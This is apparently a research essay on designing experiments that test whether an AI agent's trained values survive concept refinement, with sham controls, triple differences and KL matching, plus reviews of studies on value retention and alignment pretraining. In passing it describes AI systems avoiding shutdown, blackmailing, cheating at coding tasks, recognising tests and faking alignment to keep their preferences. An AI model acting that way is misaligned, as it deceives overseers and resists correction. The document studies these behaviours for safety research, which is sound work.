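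A control can also be too similar to the treatment. *Existential Indifference* (2026), a speculative paper about AI systems that don't seek to preserve themselves, used 500 self-descriptions by a purposeful AI as its control material. Training on them significantly lowered the model's score for attachment to goals, which the control was not supposed to do. The paper acknowledges that factual text on an unrelated subject would have been a safer control.

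Training on unrelated text can have almost no effect on how well a model predicts text about the subject under study. In *Small edits, large models* (2026), training on animal-welfare text lowered a model's perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts) on such text from 11.9 to 8.4, while a model trained on control text stayed near the starting point, at 12.4. However, a model's values could shift without changing how well it predicts text.

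Another approach keeps the form of the training but scrambles its content. *Form, Not Content?* (2026) studies whether small coding models learn from error messages. Its placebos keep the format but either remove the relevant error or pair each problem with an error from a different problem. It tests these placebos in both prompts and training. Scrambling would not suit the whale lesson, because documents that match animals with the wrong facts would teach new misconceptions.

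Sham training should lower the value score if training of any kind does, but it must not change the concept. Researchers can set in advance how much change they will tolerate, as *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026) does with a simulated population run by a language model. In that study, a placebo message passed if trust in an institution after the message differed by less than half a point on the rating scale from trust after no message. The largest difference was 0.058. In the whale experiment, the tolerance would limit the change in how often the sham copies call a whale a fish.

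### Calculating the effect of refinement

The table gives invented results for the refinement and sham arms.

| Arm | Cod spared, before and after | Whales spared, before and after | Extra fall on whales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement | 95%, then 85% | 95%, then 40% | 55 − 10 = 45 points |
| Sham | 95%, then 87% | 95%, then 83% | 12 − 8 = 4 points |

The refinement copies lost 45 points more on whales than on cod. The sham copies lost 4 points more on whales, although nobody taught them anything about whales. Subtracting one from the other attributes 41 points to refinement. In symbols, if W and C are the falls for whales and cod in each arm,

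effect = (W_refined − C_refined) − (W_sham − C_sham) = 45 − 4 = 41

Economists call this a triple difference, because it compares before with after, one arm with the other, and affected cases with unaffected ones. Comparing the two arms on whales alone would give 83 − 40, or 43 points. The triple difference subtracts 2 points because the refinement copies also did slightly worse on cod, which suggests their training had somewhat larger side effects.

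The result depends on several assumptions:

- Apart from the new concept, refinement has the same side effects as sham training. More exactly, one arm can have larger side effects if the excess is equal for cod and whales. *Semiparametric Triple Difference Estimators* (2025) explains that the extra comparison group relaxes the usual assumption that both arms would otherwise have changed in parallel.
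- The lesson doesn't change how the agent classes cod, and the sham documents don't change how it classes whales.
- Both arms face identical cases and recognise them as tests equally often.
- Scores are not so close to 100% or 0% that they hide a change (no ceiling or floor effects).

The last assumption is doubtful here, because both animals start at 95%. The agent may have a much stronger tendency to spare cod than to spare whales, but the cases may be too easy to show the difference. If both tendencies then weakened equally, the score for whales would drop first. Cases with longer detours would reveal the difference, because they lower the starting scores.

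Percentage points can also mislead when the starting scores differ. Researchers can instead use log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)) for a rate p, which stretch the scale near 0% and 100%. A fall from 99% to 95% and a fall from 90% to 63% are about equal in log-odds, although the first is 4 points and the second is 27. Højmark and colleagues report most of their results in log-odds because a rate near its limit can't move much further even if the model's tendency changes a lot. In the invented whale results, the extra fall in log-odds is 2.14 in the refinement arm and 0.32 in the sham arm, which supports the same conclusion as the percentage points.

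According to *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), an economics review, a difference-in-differences calculation removes an outside influence only if the influence adds the same amount to every group's average. Roth and Sant'Anna (2020), in *When Is Parallel Trends Sensitive to Functional Form?*, show that the choice of scale stops mattering essentially only when the groups were formed by something close to random assignment, or when the untreated outcomes are stable over time. Researchers can randomly assign copies to arms, which protects the direct comparison of whales across arms. But they can't randomly assign animals to species, so the subtraction of cod from whales still depends on the scale.

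### What the 41 points leave open

If the assumptions hold, the lesson about mammals caused the extra injuries to whales, but the calculation doesn't show how. The agent may still spare whatever it classes as fish but no longer class whales as fish. Or the documents may have changed what the agent values, for instance by emphasizing gills and scales so much that it came to care only about animals that have them. Either change would occur only in the refinement arm and affect only whales, so subtracting the sham arm's results removes neither.

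Researchers can get further on this problem by checking what each copy learned than by adding arms, which vary what the agent learns but not how the learning affects its behaviour. After learning from the same documents, one copy may reclassify both whales and dolphins, and another only whales. If the value now works through the refined concept, each copy should stop sparing exactly the animals it no longer calls fish. A copy that still calls dolphins fish but hits them is evidence against this explanation.

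The lesson can also extend the concept, for example by teaching an agent that seahorses are fish. Forgetting, clumsy steering or a general loss of concern for animals are unlikely to make the agent start sparing seahorses. But even if the agent spares exactly the animals it calls fish, its value could have changed along with the concept.

### The pattern each explanation predicts

The next table shows what the refinement copies should do under each explanation, compared with the checkpoint from before the lesson. In the recovery test, the copies get brief practice at sparing cod, and the controls are agents without value training. The second-to-last column shows what should happen to the gap between the two checkpoints when researchers tell both that they are taking a test. Rows with the same letter have the same predicted pattern.

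| Explanation | Whales | Cod | When told to spare both | Recovery test | Gap when both know it is a test | Same pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same value, refined concept | Falls | Steady | Spares both | Still hits whales | Remains | A |
| Value narrowed to small animals | Falls | Steady | Spares both | Still hits whales | Remains | A |
| Value hidden | Falls | Falls | Spares both | Improves faster than controls | Remains | – |
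| Value erased | Falls | Falls | Spares both | Improves no faster than controls | Remains | B |
| Value replaced by a preference for speed | Falls | Falls | Spares both | Improves no faster than controls | Remains | B |
| Steering skill lost | Falls | Falls | Hits both | Little change | Remains | C |
| Later cases harder | Falls | Falls | Hits both | Little change | Remains | C |
| Ability to detect whales lost | Falls | Steady | Hits whales | Still hits whales | Remains | – |
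| Whale cases recognised as simulated | Falls | Steady | Spares both | Still hits whales | Shrinks | – |

Each matching pair needs one more comparison. For pair A, researchers can add animals that differ in size but not in class, such as whale sharks. For pair B, they can run a checkpoint from before value training. It should take fewer risks to save time than an agent that has come to prefer speed. For pair C, they can run the early checkpoint on the later cases.

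Real results will usually mix several patterns. In the invented example, the whale score fell much further than the cod score, which fits the rows where cod stays steady, but the cod score also fell by 10 points. Sham training lowered the cod score by 8 points, so most of that fall probably has a general cause such as forgetting. The researchers should use the arms to divide the fall into a general part and a part specific to the lesson, then look for the cause of each part separately.

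### Matching arms by how far training moved the model

Equal numbers of documents don't guarantee equal side effects, because one set may change the model more than the other. Researchers could instead match the arms by how far training moved the model's behaviour. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, measure this distance by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probability that the original model π₀ and the trained model π give to each possible output y:

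KL(π₀ ‖ π) = Σ_y π₀(y) ln(π₀(y)/π(y))

The divergence is 0 if the two models agree. If an agent's probability of taking the detour falls from 90% to 70%, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.7) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.3), or about 0.12.

Shenfeld and colleagues averaged the divergence over inputs from the new task and compared it with the loss of performance on old tasks. In one experiment, they took a small network that could classify digits and clothes and trained it further only to tell odd digits from even ones. A curve based on the divergence accounted for 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothes. Measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58%, and measures of activation change for 52% to 55%. In language models with 3 billion parameters, the divergence accounted for 71%.

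Shenfeld and colleagues also changed the divergence deliberately. For the digit task, they worked out which training labels would give perfect accuracy with the smallest possible divergence, and a network trained on those labels forgot less than any other that reached the same accuracy. This is better evidence than a correlation, but it comes from a toy network. They say they don't know why a larger divergence leads to more forgetting or whether the relationship holds in frontier models.

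Later tests have been less favourable. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and data sets, and a larger divergence didn't always come with more forgetting. Padmanabhan and colleagues ran the test closest to concept refinement, because their models learned from documents. Their correlations ranged from −0.55 to +0.54, but each rests on only six trained models. A correlation from six models has to reach about 0.81 to be unlikely to arise by chance, so these results neither confirm the relationship nor refute it.

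Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. A model that went through reinforcement learning after fine-tuning kept more of its earlier skills than the fine-tuned model, even though it diverged further from the original. They tested only one 3-billion-parameter model, and they measured divergence on old tasks, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues measured it on the new task.

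*Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) measured behaviour closer to values after fine-tuning models on school mathematics with gentle and aggressive settings. Safety and helpfulness scores both fell as KL divergence grew. KL divergence therefore seems worth matching, though matching it can't guarantee equal side effects. Matching by weight change would be worse. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (2026), a study of image models, several training runs learned one new task almost equally well. The run with the smallest weight change kept only 23.0% of its earlier performance, while another kept 86.2%.

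Researchers also have to decide which inputs to measure the distance on. The two arms learn from different documents, so distances measured on each arm's own documents aren't strictly comparable. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that staying close to the original model on new data protects old behaviour only if the new and old data are similar. A theorem in *TMS* (2026) uses the distance on the test itself. For any score between 0 and 1, the average score can't change by more than the average of √(2 KL) over the test cases, with the two models swapped in the formula. If this KL divergence is 0.02 on every test case, the average score has moved by at most 0.2.

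Researchers should match the arms on tasks that don't involve the value, such as deliveries through empty water or past buoys. Matching them on the whale cases would defeat the purpose of the experiment. If refinement makes the agent hit whales, its behaviour in those cases has changed a lot, and a sham copy could match it only by changing its behaviour towards whales just as much.

Experimenters can save several checkpoints during sham training and compare the refinement copies with the sham copies closest to them in distance. Suppose the sham copies spare 87% of cod and 83% of whales at a distance of 0.10, and 82% and 76% at 0.15. If the refinement copies end up at 0.12, sham copies at that distance would spare about 85% of cod and 80% of whales. The refinement copies also spare 85% of cod, so their greater distance explains why they do slightly worse on cod than the sham copies at 0.10.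 Matching on distance increases the extra fall on whales in the sham arm from 4 points to 5, which reduces the estimated effect of refinement from 41 points to 40.

### Repeating the training

With 100 cases for each animal, chance in the test cases alone could shift the 41 points by about 15 in either direction. More cases would reduce this error, but with only one copy in each arm, researchers can't tell how much the result depends on chance during training. They would need several copies in each arm, trained with different random seeds, to measure that.

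Three copies per condition may not be enough. Suppose three refinement copies show extra falls on whales of 45, 20 and 61 points, and three sham copies show 4, −3 and 11. The averages differ by 38 points, but the refinement copies vary so much that the difference falls just short of significance at the usual 5% level in a standard statistical test.

Repeating training runs matters more when the conditions being compared are carefully matched. *Assert, don't describe* reports an attempt to trace how single features of writing style influence a model, using pairs of sentences that differed in only one feature. The two sentences in each pair had nearly identical effects on training, and the remaining difference was mostly noise from the order of the training examples.

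Researchers should also repeat the value training several times and put copies of each resulting checkpoint in every arm. If every copy comes from one value-trained checkpoint, the experiment shows only what happens to that agent's value, which may have been unusually fragile.

### Blinded judges and registered predictions

Software can count the injured animals in the simulated sea, but experiments on language models often need judges to read transcripts. A judge who knows which arm a transcript came from may be biased toward the result the researchers expect. The judge in the personhood experiment didn't know about the implanted belief and marked the model down for expressing it. Researchers can avoid both errors by giving the judge the same description of all the possible lessons with every transcript, without revealing which one the model received.

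Researchers should also check that the blinding worked. *The nature of alpha modulation through neurofeedback* (2025) reports an experiment in which people tried to control a signal from their brain activity while some received fake feedback. Afterwards, both groups gave similar ratings of how much control they had felt and how random the feedback had seemed. For language models, researchers could ask a second judge to guess which arm each transcript came from. If it guesses much better than chance, the first judge could have done so too.

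Researchers also need a rule for unusable outputs. Højmark and colleagues discarded garbled outputs and those without a valid solution, including refusals. If refinement makes a model refuse more often, discarding refusals could remove some of the change the experiment is meant to detect. Researchers should therefore report how many outputs they discard in each arm.

Researchers should register such rules before they see any results, along with which animals the value covers after the lesson, how the agent must answer the questions about whales, how many copies they will train, and the pattern they expect in each column of the table. Registration makes later changes visible. *Calibrating the Instrument* had registered a predicted order in which its messages would raise trust. When the researchers examined the wording of one supposedly positive message after the fact, they found that it worked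 as a negative one, and they revised the order before evaluating it. Readers can see that the results agree with a revised prediction, which is weaker support than agreement with the original would have been.

### Trying the design on known cases

Researchers can test the design on agents whose behaviour changed for a known reason before applying it to one where the cause is unknown. They could build one agent with a weakened value, one with clumsy steering and one with only a corrected concept, then have a colleague who doesn't know which is which diagnose them from the results.

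Højmark and colleagues did something similar with models they had trained to please the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership. They first used documents to teach each model one authority's preference at a time, and measured how far its behaviour shifted. This failed because the shift was about the same whichever authority the documents described. For example, a model trained to please the leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style and concluded that the leadership must want it too. When the documents instead gave two authorities conflicting preferences, the method correctly identified which authority each model had been trained to please, on a set of short Python tasks.

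An agent taught that biologists no longer class whales as fish might similarly infer that its trainers no longer mind if it hits whales. It would then still care about its trainers' wishes, as it did before, and the table of patterns would not distinguish it from an agent that applies its own value through a better concept. Researchers could separate the two by adding a lesson that the trainers still want whales spared. An agent that follows its trainers' wishes should go back to sparing whales, while one that spares only what it classes as fish should not.

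## Can small experiments say anything about frontier systems?

The full design needs several trained copies in every arm, and preferably several value-trained checkpoints to start from. Training that many copies of a frontier system would be extremely expensive, so most researchers will have to use small models and will need some reason to think that the results hold for large ones. None of the studies discussed here refined a concept behind a trained value at several model sizes. The best available evidence comes from related experiments, in which researchers trained a model to have a goal or tendency, trained it on something else, and then tested how much of the goal or tendency remained.

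### Maze agents that kept their first goal

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to find objects in small mazes. Each training maze contained one object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agent gained a point for reaching it and lost a tenth of a point for every other move. The main analysis covers 108 agents, of which 12 learned a single goal and 96 learned one goal and then another.

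The experimenters put two objects in each test maze and recorded which one the agent reached first. They used 24 objects, including a colour and two shapes that never served as goals, which gave 276 test environments, one for each pair. Each agent attempted each environment 100 times. Training had never required these agents to choose between objects, so they might have behaved erratically.

Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, as in chess ratings, so that the chance of choosing one object over another depended only on the difference between their scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. On average, the scores correctly predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the held-out pairs, excluding near-ties. This average includes 190 agents from a larger data set, whose training mazes also contained unrewarded objects.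 The preferences were fairly consistent, but the figure doesn't show that anyone could have predicted them from an agent's training.

Agents retained first-stage values after the second stage. An agent that learned to pursue blue diamonds and then red crosses still strongly favoured blue objects and diamond shapes, compared with an agent trained only on red crosses. Brown and Young found the same pattern across the two-stage agents when they compared them with agents whose training differed only in the feature being tested.

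However, the second stage taught a new goal and was not meant to make an agent's concept of a diamond more accurate. Its mazes also contained no blue diamonds (unless they were the new goal), so an agent lost nothing by continuing to value them. Concept refinement likewise neither rewards nor punishes the old value, so the result is mildly encouraging for value retention during refinement, but it is no evidence about what happens when the boundary of a valued category moves.

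### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from the goals it had trained on. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces the agent's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, w, as many as there are colours and shapes. An object with features φ has the value

v = φ · Sw

where S is a table that records how easily the agents learn each feature and how far training on one feature affects others. The higher an object's value, the more likely the agent is to go to it. Training on a goal changes w until the goal's value reaches a target, 1/τ, where τ is smaller for agents that learn their goals more thoroughly. If the maze contains no other object, the result is approximately

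w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − v_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ

In words, training makes the smallest change that brings the goal up to its target value.

In a simplified version, suppose the agent learns all features equally easily and never confuses them, every feature's value starts at 0, and the target is 1. The agent then divides whatever value each new goal still lacks equally between the goal's colour and shape.

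| Training | Red | Blue | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

In the second row, blue and diamond keep their values because training on red crosses doesn't lower them. In the last row, the agent already values red when it meets its first red cross, so the red cross's value starts halfway to the target. Red becomes more valuable, and the cross shape gains only half as much value as it does in the first row. Brown and Young observed both effects in the real agents.

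An agent that already avoids everything that moves would score nearly perfectly when researchers train it to spare fish, and it might learn very little about fish. Refining its concept of fish would then be unlikely to disturb its value, for reasons unrelated to how well values survive.

The full model has 57 fitted quantities, shared by all 298 agents. It identified the preferred object in 79% of clear cases when Brown and Young set aside attempts in which the agent reached neither object, and in 88% on a measure that included them. Both figures come from the data they used for fitting. In a harder test, they fitted the model only to agents with one goal and then used it to predict the agents with two. Its average error, measured by KL divergence, was 0.185, compared with 0.264 for a version that uses only the last goal and 0.378 for assuming every outcome is equally likely. This supports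 persistence, because the model predicts much worse without it. A version that leaves out the order of the goals did nearly as well as the full model overall, so order seems to matter less than the choice of goals.

The fitted table S also shows that training on diamonds raised the value of circles, which were never goals, about a third as much as it raised the value of diamonds. Researchers could use this confusion in a real refinement experiment. They could teach a diamond-seeking agent to tell the two shapes apart, without rewarding it for reaching either, and see whether it then stops going to circles.

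These results all come from one type of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single run for each sequence of goals.

### Stories about how AI systems behave

Language models learn partly from text about AI, including stories in which AI systems deceive people or seize power. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes a model behave the same way. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens and varied only the material about AI. For two of the models, about 1% of the text consisted of generated documents in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice. The AI takes the aligned action in one model's documents and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown, in the other's.

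The researchers then gave the models 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. They had based the documents on the questions drawn from articles and similar sources, and held out those drawn from a textbook. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

| Text about AI | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| As found on the web | 45% | 40% |
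| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned stories added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned stories added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned stories had a large effect even on the held-back questions, whereas the misaligned stories had a small effect that didn't extend to those questions.

All the models then went through the same post-training, which included examples of safe behaviour. On the article questions, when prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on aligned stories chose the misaligned option 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary web text. A tendency from pretraining had therefore survived a good deal of later training.

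More surprisingly, the model that had read the misaligned stories throughout pretraining was less misaligned after post-training than the one trained on ordinary web text. Tice and colleagues suggest that early examples of bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. But when they added such stories only near the end of pretraining, they found increases in misalignment that lasted through post-training. The direction of the effect therefore depended on when the stories were added, even though model size stayed the same.

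### The same stories in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) extends this work to a model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. Midtraining is a stage between general pretraining and the final training for behaviour and reasoning. One copy of the model went through midtraining on about 340 million tokens of the aligned stories, another on the same number of tokens of the misaligned ones, and a third skipped midtraining. All three then went through the same reasoning training, which used mathematics, coding and question answering but no safety material.

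To check whether the three arms differed in ability, OpenAI tested them on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and on programming problems from Codeforces competitions. The scores didn't differ significantly and were normal for models of this size and amount of training. A general loss of skill is therefore unlikely to explain differences in the alignment tests, though the arms could still differ in a narrower skill, such as using tools.

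| Test | Result after reasoning training |
|---|---|
| Article questions from the earlier study | Aligned stories best, then no stories, then misaligned stories |
| Textbook questions from the earlier study | Smaller differences |
| Seven chat tests, including deception and blackmail | No consistent difference between the two kinds of stories |
| Agent tasks, including covert rule-breaking and cheating at impossible coding problems | No significant difference between the three copies on average |

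The differences shrank as the tests became less like the stories. OpenAI's summary says that the harm from the misaligned stories tends to disappear after reasoning training, but the detailed results still show a clear difference on the article questions.

The stories may never have created a tendency that extended to the agent tasks, so the lack of a difference on those tasks does not necessarily mean that retention failed.

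On all seven chat tests, both copies trained on stories scored at least as well as the copy trained without them. The improvement was substantial on two tests, the blackmail test and a benchmark of concern for human well-being. Misaligned stories improved both scores, and they improved the well-being score more than aligned stories did, so the improvement can't be due simply to the AI in the stories behaving well. If OpenAI had trained only the copy with aligned stories, it would naturally have concluded that good examples had made the model better. The content of the aligned stories may still have contributed something on the blackmail test, where they helped more than the misaligned ones. Højmark and colleagues found a similar pattern in an early checkpoint of o3, which became more honest after training on either of two opposite sets of documents.

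OpenAI suggests that both sets of stories may have made alignment more prominent to the model. It also raises the possibility that such training makes models better at recognising tests. The experiment can't separate these explanations. It also had no sham arm, a copy trained on 340 million tokens of unrelated stories, which would show whether the subject mattered at all. Each kind of story had only one run, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

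The two studies don't show whether the effect fades with scale, because their models differed in more than size. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, the aligned stories cut misaligned choices from 45% to 9%, and the differences on the same questions were smaller in the larger model. But the larger model also went through reasoning training, reasoned before answering, and already behaved much better on these questions. The timing and amount of the stories differed too, though this probably had less effect. Tice and colleagues found that 500 million tokens of aligned stories in the last 1% of pretraining left 15.2% misaligned choices after post-training, close to the 13.2% for a model trained on about ten times as many throughout pretraining. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to train models of several sizes in the same way.

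### Four models and two stages of training

*Value Drifts* comes closer to this, because it applies the same training to models from two families with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers asked each model 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to estimate the probability that each response supported, opposed or was neutral towards a position. They tested checkpoints throughout supervised fine-tuning and the preference training that followed.

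Fine-tuning on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, made every model more neutral on every topic. The table gives the rise in the probability of a neutral response, in percentage points. The averages are calculated from the published figures for each topic.

| Model | Immigration | Abortion | Average over 11 topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 3 billion parameters | 38 | 73 | 41 |
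| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 36 | 76 | 41 |
| Qwen 3, 4 billion parameters | 36 | 58 | 34 |
| Qwen 3, 8 billion parameters | 31 | 40 | 30 |

The direction was the same in all 44 combinations of model and topic. The size of the effect was nearly the same in the two Llama models, but somewhat smaller in the larger Qwen model than in the smaller one. Most of the change came in the first tenth of fine-tuning. (The published timings for the two Llama models are identical in every cell, which may be a copying error.)

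Weaker effects were less consistent. Fine-tuning on Alpaca, a set of generated instructions and answers, changed the probability of a neutral response on immigration by 1, 1, 5 and −7 points in the same four models. A researcher who had tested only the first three might have predicted a small rise in the fourth.

Preference training on standard data changed the models' positions much less, although support for climate action still rose by 20 and 27 points with two of the three methods in the smallest Llama model. The preferred and rejected responses in such data usually take nearly the same position, so they give the model little reason to change its own. When the researchers built pairs that took opposite positions, DPO had a large effect. With anti-immigration responses preferred, the probability of opposing immigration rose by 46 points in the 3-billion-parameter Llama model and by 16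 points in the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both had trained on WildChat first. (The corresponding figures after Alpaca are identical for the two models, so at least one set is probably wrong.)

Like the maze agents, these models mostly kept what they learned first unless later training directly opposed it. This is some reason to expect that a lesson about mammals would weaken a value less than training that rewards a competing value, although preference training is not concept refinement either.

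### How far below the frontier are these models?

| Study | Size of the models | Later training |
|---|---|---|
| Brown and Young | 4.8 million parameters | A second goal |
| *Value Drifts* | 3 to 8 billion parameters | Preference training |
| Tice and colleagues | 6.9 billion parameters | Chat and safety training |
| OpenAI | About the size of o4-mini | Reasoning training |

Tice and colleagues describe their models as orders of magnitude smaller than the largest production models. If that means at least 100 times smaller, then the maze agents, which are about 1,400 times smaller than Tice and colleagues' models, are more than 100,000 times smaller than the largest production models. OpenAI's o4-mini is by far the closest to the frontier, but it was a small model even when it came out in April 2025, and OpenAI has released several generations of stronger models since.

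The models in small experiments differ from frontier systems in capability as well as size. Tice and colleagues' models often score about as well on benchmarks as Llama 2, which dates from 2023. The models can't reason over long texts, use tools or work as agents, so the researchers had to test them with single questions that had two possible answers. Frontier developers are more concerned with what a model does over a long task when it has real opportunities to misbehave. OpenAI's model could attempt such tasks, and the stories made no significant difference on them on average.

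### Reasons to expect similar results

The language models in these studies learn in much the same way as frontier systems, so an effect caused by the training procedure could appear at any model size. The maze agents use a different kind of network, designed for images, but they also learn through reinforcement in stages.

Some mechanisms have already been found in more than one kind of model. Palit and colleagues used very small networks to work out the shift that hides old facts. The same shift also appeared in OLMo 2 1B, and removing part of it brought many of the facts back. Similar scores in two models would be weaker evidence, because they can have different causes, whereas the intervention tests a specific one.

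Researchers can also make predictions at one level of complexity and test them at the next. Brown and Young fitted their model to agents with one goal and used it to predict agents with two. Researchers could do the same with model size by fitting a curve to small models and predicting a larger one before training it. Tice and colleagues cite work by Ji and colleagues suggesting that tendencies from pretraining become more influential as models and data sets grow. If so, a value learned early might be harder to dislodge in a frontier system than in a small one.

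### Reasons to doubt it

A value-retention experiment changes one concept and leaves others alone, but capability gains in frontier systems are rarely so narrow. A stronger successor to the underwater agent would learn more about whales, pain, fishing, ecology and the purposes of its trainers. Any of this could change how it treats cod. Researchers would then have no unaffected cases for comparison, and the triple difference would not work. They could still teach a frontier model a single lesson about mammals, but this would test how a large model responds to a small correction, not whether its values survive a large gain in capability.

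Developers also train values and skills together, whereas the experiments keep them apart. OpenAI left safety training out of its study so that it wouldn't obscure the effect of the stories. By contrast, 150,000 of the 2.15 million conversations that Tice and colleagues used for supervised fine-tuning were about safety. If a frontier model's concept of harm changes while it is still getting examples of harmless behaviour, the examples may repair a weakened value before anyone notices, or directly teach the model where the new boundary of harm lies. A small experiment without such examples could overestimate how much of the value is lost, or misidentify what preserved it.

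A more capable model may also reflect on its values, which no maze agent can do. If it learned that whales are mammals, it might consider why its trainers wanted fish spared and decide that the reason applies to whales. It might also try to protect its values from further training. Tice and colleagues discuss the possibility that a model recognises it is being trained and pretends to be aligned to keep its preferences, but their own models are too weak to do this. This seems the most serious objection to extrapolating from small models, because if an ability is absent at every tested size, even a smooth curve up to 8 billion parameters can't be used to predict when it will appear.

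Evaluation awareness causes a similar problem. Researchers disagree about how much it grows with model size, but if larger models recognise more tests, a value may seem to survive better in them than in smaller models even when it doesn't.

### A mechanism, a direction or a magnitude

These objections are stronger against some claims than others. A researcher might claim that the same mechanism operates in large models, that an effect has the same direction there, or that it has about the same magnitude.

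A mechanism found in small experiments can carry over to frontier systems even if its effects there are hard to see. In the mazes, an agent learned little about crosses when it could already reach the goal by pursuing red. Similarly, a language model may learn little about the intended value if it already refuses most of the requests that value training is supposed to make it refuse. Researchers could check by giving the same value training to copies of a model that start with different refusal rates, then comparing their behavior in cases where general caution and the intended value lead to different actions. If the mechanism appeared in these copies too, it would be worth looking for in a frontier system, though other processes might outweigh it.

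The direction of an effect is less certain to carry over. In *Value Drifts*, large effects had the same direction in all four models, but small effects did not. Training on the misaligned stories made Tice and colleagues' model worse before post-training, but after post-training it did better than the model trained on ordinary web text. In OpenAI's study, misaligned stories lowered scores on questions similar to those the stories were based on, but raised scores on the well-being benchmark. A prediction about direction must therefore specify the test and the later training as well as what the model is taught. The claim that concept refinement weakens values is too vague to be confirmed or refuted in a frontier system.

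Small experiments provide very little basis for predicting the size of effects in frontier systems. The same preference data increased opposition to immigration almost three times as much in one model as in another of similar size. The experiments also cover a narrow range of model sizes, so predictions far beyond that range depend heavily on the assumed trend. Suppose researchers ran the whale experiment on models with 1, 3 and 9 billion parameters and found that the lesson lowered the share of whales spared by 40, 30 and 20 percentage points (invented figures). Those results would roughly fit an effect that shrinks by 10 points each time the model triples in size, or one that shrinks by a quarter.

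| Parameters | If it falls by 10 points each time | If it falls by a quarter each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 40 | 40 |
| 3 billion | 30 | 30 |
| 9 billion | 20 | 22.5 |
| 27 billion | 10 | about 17 |
| 729 billion | −20 | about 7 |

The two rules differ by only 2.5 points at 9 billion parameters, well within the margin of error for 100 cases per animal. At 729 billion, their predictions differ even in direction, since the first rule predicts that the lesson would make the agent spare more whales. The researchers could write down both predictions and then train a model with 27 billion parameters, using enough cases and copies to tell 10 points from 17. That would probably rule out at least one curve, but that model would still be 27 times smaller than the one they want to know about.
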